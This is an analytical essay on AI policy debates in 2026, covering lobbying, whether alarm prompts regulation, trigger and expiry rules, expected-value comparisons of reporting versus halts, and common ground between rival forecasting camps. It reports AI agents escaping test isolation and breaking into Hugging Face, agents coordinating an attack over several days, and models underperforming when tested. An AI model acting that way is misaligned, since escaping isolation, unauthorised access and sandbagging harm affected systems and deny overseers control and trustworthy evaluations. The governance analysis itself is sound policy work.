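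Mulgan and the right-wing critics can both be partly right. A large company might welcome an audit rule that a small competitor can't afford to follow, and lobby against a rule that lets officials stop its own training runs. To find out whether companies do this, researchers would have to compare each company's public statements with its lobbying on particular clauses, because a general statement in favour of "regulation" reveals very little.

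The reaction to Coxon's viral posts is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction reliably delays regulation. Many groups that oppose regulation attacked him and his allies, apparently because they expected the alarm to make regulation more likely. These groups follow Congress closely, so their expectation carries some weight.

The evidence from campaign spending is also mixed. Gage counts $72.3 million in election spending by AI-focused super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates. Groups that favour faster development spent $27.9 million of this, while safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. Two of the populist groups opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. It is hard to know how much the money mattered, because Democrats did well nationally and groups often oppose candidates who are already struggling.

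The evidence supports the claim that companies have a motive to influence rules and spend heavily to do so, but it doesn't show that arguments about extinction delay those rules.

### Does alarm bring rules instead?

A burst of government activity followed the warnings of 2026. This sequence is weaker evidence than it first appears for the belief, held by some safety advocates, that alarm leads to action.

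| Date | Incidents and warnings | Laws, agreements and investigations |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | | California's SB 53 becomes law |
| March 2026 | | New York enacts its final RAISE Act |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |
| 23 July | | Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 2 August | | The EU's power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models begins |
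| 8 September | Coxon resigns | |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace | |
| 14 September | Trump calls the fears a hoax | |
| 29 September | | Trump and six companies sign the accord |
| 6 November | | The EU questions OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped agents |
| 16 November | | California sues OpenAI |

Several of these measures were under way long before the warnings. California passed SB 53 almost a year before Coxon resigned, and the EU had set its enforcement date in advance. The FRONTIER Act appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it grew out of a draft from June. Earlier alarms, such as the 2023 statement on extinction signed by leading scientists and company heads, might have influenced these laws, but the alarm of September 2026 came too late to do so.

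The accord is a better candidate, since it came three weeks after Coxon's posts, but the timing could still be a coincidence. If governments took notable steps on AI at random, averaging one a month, they would take about 0.69 steps in three weeks on average. The chance of at least one step in the three weeks after any given warning would be 1 − e^(−0.69), or about 50%, even if warnings had no effect.

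A common cause could also explain why investigations followed the warnings. The Hugging Face attack gave Coxon one of his main examples and officials a reason to investigate. Other pressures were growing at the same time. Share prices were falling, and opposition to data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections.

The content of the measures is better evidence of what prompted them than their timing is. The accord asks companies to ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways, which matches incidents three signatories had disclosed, as Mascellino notes. The EU's questions and California's lawsuit also concern agents that had already escaped from tests, so the case that incidents lead to governance is stronger than the case that forecasts do.

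Coxon's warning may still have made the incidents harder to ignore. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI gained more public prominence in one week that month than in the whole previous year. It is unknown whether that attention changed what Trump was willing to sign, and the final text was much weaker than what Amodei had asked for.

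## Which rules can people accept who disagree about AI's future?

Two people can disagree about whether AI will transform the world within ten years and still support the same rule, as long as each thinks its benefits justify the burden it imposes. Rules that impose a light burden meet that condition under a much wider range of forecasts than rules that impose a heavy one. But it is hard to find light rules that also do some good before anyone has firm evidence of how large the danger is.

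### Too early or too late

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting on thin evidence may entrench a bad rule, while waiting may leave people unprotected. Waiting doesn't always bring better evidence, because researchers can't reliably explain why a model behaves as it does, and developers keep much of what they know private. A major law usually takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month, and a developer may replace a model before outsiders understand it.

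*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes the technology scholar David Collingridge on a problem that predates AI: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the internet's first protocols were designed for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers warned about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and it spread to 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted the student, but the weaknesses remained and became part of the commercial internet.

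The US government acted too soon on encryption. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed mandatory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount this history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026).

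Both sources chose cases that illustrate their own arguments, so the cases can't show which mistake is more common. They do suggest asking how hard each mistake is to undo, since the government could repeal its encryption rules but nobody could go back and redesign the internet.

### Reports, triggers and expiry dates

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends acting on the best available evidence, stating what is uncertain, monitoring the results and revising the rules. It calls this approach adaptive governance. Legislators can write it into law in a few ways.

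Requiring developers to report incidents gets evidence to officials sooner. It doesn't stop developers from building anything, so society loses little if the danger turns out to be small. Several states and the EU already have such requirements. But officials hear only about what the law counts as an incident, and a report of a disaster comes too late to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues also note that these schemes are too new for anyone to know how useful they will be.

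A trigger is a rule, set in advance, that says what must happen if a later test gives a certain result. People who think the result will never come can accept the rule because they don't expect it to take effect. Those who expect the result next year get a response that is already agreed, so they don't have to win the argument again during a crisis. Companies' safety frameworks are voluntary versions of such rules.

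Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a version for models that developers use internally, based on the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. Each model would get a score:

risk score = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is how many systems and users it can affect. A and R range from 0 to 1. A higher score would require stricter isolation, more testing and more audits. For a highly autonomous model in a sandbox, A might be 0.9 and R only 0.01, for a score of 0.009 × C. If the sandbox leaked and R were really 0.5, the score should have been 50 times higher. OpenAI thought it had isolated its agents in July 2026, so this formula alone could have given the agents a low score just before they broke into Hugging Face. Mehta anticipates the problem by setting a minimum value of R for very capable models.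 A dangerous test result would also tighten controls immediately, whatever the score, but this depends on the test working, and models sometimes underperform when they are tested.

An expiry date ends a rule unless legislators renew it, which makes the rule easier to accept for someone who worries about getting stuck with it. California's yearly review of its thresholds is weaker, because the rule stays in force if nobody acts. Neither approach guarantees that legislators will seriously reconsider a rule. In 2001 Congress put an expiry date of 2005 on many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers, then made most of them permanent in 2006. A divided legislature could also let a useful rule expire because of an unrelated dispute. Expiry dates seem best suited to burdensome restrictions, while a regular review is enough for a light reporting duty.

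### Who should pay for what

Suppose an AI disaster would cost 1,000 units and has probability *p*. A reporting rule costs 1 unit and cuts the loss by 10%, or 100 units. It is worth its cost if:

100 × *p* > 1, so *p* > 1%

A broad halt to frontier development costs 200 units and cuts the loss by 90%, or 900 units:

900 × *p* > 200, so *p* > about 22%

The table shows the expected benefit minus the cost for someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2% and for someone who puts it at 40%.

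| Rule | At 2% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | +1 | +39 |
| Broad halt | −182 | +160 |

Both should support the reporting rule, even though one thinks disaster is 20 times as likely as the other does. They will disagree about the halt until one of them greatly changes their estimate.

Reports might bring about that change. If, very optimistically, they showed in time whether the disaster was coming, the government could halt development only if it was. For the person at 2%, this option is worth 0.02 × (900 − 200) = 14 units, seven times the 2 units that the rule saves directly. The person at 40% would gain 280 units from a well-timed halt, compared with 160 from halting regardless. Real reports will be much less clear, so these figures are upper limits, but even an optimist can have reason to want the information.

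### What the sum hides

The agreement depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If the reporting rule cut the loss by only 1%, it would be worth its cost only if the risk were above 10%, and the person who puts the risk at 2% would oppose it. Bengio and colleagues say there is still little evidence of how well AI risk management works in practice. The effect of the halt is just as uncertain. If other countries kept building and the halt cut the loss by only 45%, its threshold would rise to 44%, so even the person who puts the risk at 40% would reject it. The one-year pause in the earlier example had a threshold of only 1%, mainly because that example assumed a loss 200 times the cost of the pause, while here the loss is only five times the cost of the halt.

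Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues against precise-looking odds of catastrophe and for examining how the catastrophe would come about. For the reporting rule, that would mean asking who reads the reports and what they can do about them. Good answers might improve the calculation more than a better estimate of the probability of catastrophe would.

The common unit also hides differences in values. A halt could make today's patients wait longer for a drug, while a disaster could harm people who haven't been born. Some people would refuse to put any finite number on extinction. Others think it is wrong to restrict a company because criminals might misuse its product, even if the calculated benefit exceeds the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan want a stronger justification for rules that act on predicted harms, bypass normal lawmaking or restrict people who aren't directly responsible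 for the harm.

Adopting one rule can also change the value of another. If reporting has already reduced the possible loss to 900 units, a halt would prevent 810 of them and be worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is above about 25%. Someone who puts the chance at 23% would therefore support a halt on its own but reject it once the reporting rule was in place. The reporting rule could also make a halt easier to enforce, which would raise the halt's value.

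### Two camps write an essay together

In April 2025, two widely read works described opposite futures for AI. In the scenario *AI 2027*, as described in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), AI agents surpass people at virtually every task within two years, and the United States and China enter an arms race. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts gradual change, as with electricity or the internet. It recommends reducing uncertainty and building resilience instead of drastic measures.

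In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, oliviahelens notes that the phrase "normal technology" combines a description of today's AI, a prediction about its future and advice on how to treat it. A reader can accept some of the advice without believing the prediction. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground between the two worldviews is hard to find.

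Two camps that disagree about AI's future have found common ground on the next few years. At a workshop in July 2025, members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the magazine *Asterisk* that November, lists 11 points of agreement. The co-authors from the *AI 2027* side were Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

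Both sides want developers to disclose their safety measures and want independent auditors to evaluate systems during and after training. They support stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside safety researchers. They think governments should hire enough technical experts to follow the industry and watch for rapid progress that companies keep secret. They also agree that nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned.

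Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen still disagree with Kapoor and Narayanan about what comes later. They all use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033, and all three expected progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a laboratory can produce strong AGI by itself, because a system would have to learn from real use, which takes time.

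Kapoor and Narayanan expect outside controls to help keep AI manageable even if alignment remains imperfect. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If that forecast is right, audits and disclosure are useful preparation but can't keep people safe for long.

Some of the agreement also requires less compromise than it seems to. Both camps accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it wouldn't be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade. People can accept both statements while disagreeing completely about whether strong AGI will arrive that soon.

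### One year of forecasts

The essay predicted that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. That forecast looks on track, because AI was already superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity by mid-2026, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues.

Two other forecasts look too cautious. The authors expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics, that forecast proved wrong within a year, when an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They also wrote that AI wouldn't be able to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. But in July 2026, hundreds of agents coordinated an attack over several days without anyone directing them.

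The authors were closer on reliability. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, and in 2026 agents were still failing more than a third of their attempts at everyday tasks on ShellBench. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* recalls Narayanan saying that a fairly general-purpose assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his view. The ShellBench results suggest that such an assistant hasn't quite arrived, though that depends on what counts as "fairly general-purpose". The authors also expected AI to speed up research without a dramatic jump. This roughly fits METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the expectation may not hold if the pace keeps rising.

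Opponents can share a forecast and both be wrong. The measures they agreed on have held up better than the forecast because they don't depend much on it. For example, secret progress is a reason for disclosure whether it comes in 2027 or 2040.

Agreement hasn't produced a federal law, however. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan noted no concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and protection for researchers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require audits but hasn't passed. Meanwhile, businesses are adopting AI without waiting for a law. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can protect against the risks. This is a step towards giving AI autonomous control, though not the same thing.

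### The missing quadrant

Kapoor and Narayanan developed their position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when they launched a research organisation called STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts views of AI on two axes. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change.

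People in the top left expect superintelligence to remove those bottlenecks. They include many AI company leaders, but also some of their fiercest critics, who therefore focus on slowing AI down. People in the bottom right want to protect existing jobs and institutions, and use the bottlenecks to limit AI. STABL places itself in the top right, which takes both superintelligence and the bottlenecks seriously. Its founders think few people hold this position.

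In medicine, for example, one side predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the other replies that new drugs still need years of clinical trials. STABL's founders agree about the trials but would also ask how to make them faster without making them less safe.

The chart flatters its makers by putting them in the corner for people who take everything seriously. Kokotajlo and his co-authors would say they have considered the bottlenecks and expect AI to overcome them. Still, the chart separates two questions that people often treat as one, which reveals another possible area of agreement. People who expect rapid progress and people who want to protect institutions could both support strengthening hospitals and power grids.

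### Can defences keep up?

Resilience means being able to withstand harm, recover and adapt. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) proposes making resilience the central goal of AI policy because experts disagree so much about AI's future.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, which means spreading out defences instead of relying on restricted access to dangerous models as a single barrier. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so keeping that barrier in place would take ever stricter measures, perhaps including licences for new models. After the first internet worms, programmers mostly improved software and paid people to report flaws, without anyone having to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough and that 15-year-olds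 could bring down leading shopping sites. For AI, they want the same effort to cover schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, along with better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

Derek Thompson, a journalist who largely accepts their view of AI and jobs, disagrees with them about AI's dangers. He argues that AI develops abilities its makers didn't foresee, which could justify stopping companies from selling a product, because it is hard to prepare a hospital, for example, for an attack that nobody has imagined.

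Speed is an even bigger problem for resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's economic effects to be slow because organisations change slowly, but the same slowness would delay hospitals and schools in defending themselves. They acknowledge that an attacker can skip the process of organisational change. In Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws, for example, maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws listed in its ledger. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly can add that resilience helps only if someone is still able to recover.

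Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions gain a few months at most, so the urgent task is to use that time well. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders a head start. But a head start of months may still be too short if repairs take years.

"Resilience" may also attract support because it is vague, and people who agree on the word may still disagree about how to spend the budget. More than 50 experts gave their views for ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* and couldn't fully agree on a definition. For a backup team it meant restoring a system after an agent had deleted something, while a governance team wanted proof for regulators.

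### Twenty-six rehearsals

RAND's *Infinite Potential* asked people to respond to an AGI crisis as if it had already begun. Between April 2025 and May 2026, researchers ran 26 games about economic and social disruption. The games usually had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players included former officials, business and civil-society leaders, and policy experts from the United States, Europe and Asia.

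In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than unemployment systems or retraining could respond. They also worried that income-tax revenue would fall just as demand for public spending rose, and that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist governments. The recommendations include monitoring the labour market in real time and adopting a trigger rule, under which emergency spending approved in advance starts when job losses pass a set threshold. Governments should also be able to test frontier models without relying on developers' own reports, and have plans for dealing with dominant AI companies. The players found no easy answer to competition with China, because moving fast could cause unrest at home, but the country could lose its lead if it slowed down.

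Games like these can reveal gaps before a crisis, such as when a former official tries to use an emergency power that doesn't exist. They can also show how people handle pressure, which is part of their purpose according to Girven, one of the researchers. Even experienced policymakers struggled with another scenario, in which China announced a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year while an American company claimed to have reached it already.

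The games can't show how likely such a crisis is, because every player had to accept that it was happening. A game about an economic crisis will also produce worries about jobs. Nobody had to pay for the proposals or find out whether they worked, and the players weren't a representative sample of any wider group. An internal AI tool summarised the notes before RAND reviewed the result. A companion volume of RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers 26 games on loss of control. Some games may appear in both volumes, since the dates overlap and one scenario has the same name, so the total may be less than 52.

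### Settling for too little

If the danger is great, rules that everyone accepts may be far too weak. In the worked example, the person at 40% gives up 121 units of expected benefit by settling for the reporting rule, which prevents only 10% of the possible loss.

A weak rule can also block a stronger one. Bommasani and colleagues write that the first federal tobacco rule, in 1966, required only a line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line over tougher warnings, and weak federal regulation overrode stronger state efforts. A federal AI law that required reports but cancelled stricter state laws could repeat that mistake.

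Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, would reply that light rules now can make strong ones possible later. They want governments to gather information, hire experts and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly, so that governments can act competently if the danger becomes clear. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Optimists and pessimists could disagree about how to use this capacity, but "they should agree on building it". Fist and colleagues make a similar point about slowing the automation of AI research. They aren't sure a slowdown will be necessary, but say their preferred way of achieving it would be impossible without preparation now.

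This is a good reply if the evidence arrives in time to act, but people who expect a sudden leap in ability have little reason to think it will. Others fear that governments would misuse the new capacity. Fist and colleagues therefore reject any new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. A compromise is safer for pessimists if it leaves stricter laws in place and gives a named official the power to respond to reports. Optimists have more reason to accept that power if it applies only after a specified test result and expires unless legislators renew it.

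### Who can afford a light duty, and who gets asked?

Even light requirements can favour large companies, because much of the cost is fixed. If lawyers and record-keeping cost $3 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $30 billion in revenue and 3% for one with $100 million. Bommasani and colleagues warn against burdensome requirements that protect established companies from newcomers.

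Lawmakers can reduce this problem by tying duties to a company's size and its models' abilities, as Mehta proposes and several states partly do already. Standard forms would help too. But revenue thresholds can exempt a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. The lightest duties, such as reporting serious incidents, should therefore probably apply to every frontier developer, as they already do under the three state laws.

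Large companies can also influence what counts as common ground. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by submitting large volumes of complex information. Its analysis of public comments offers some reassurance, since universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and law than other commenters. But *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American states' policy reports, found that industry carried disproportionate weight on the committees behind the reports, which barely considered slowing or refusing AI.

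The *Asterisk* essay has a similar gap. Its authors disagree about almost everything beyond the next few years, but they all think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, and many of them might disagree. *Regulating AI* points to scholars who would first ask what evidence of benefits justifies the spread of AI. A reporting rule could require developers to provide that evidence along with their risk assessments. Optimists should have little reason to object, since they expect the evidence to support their case.
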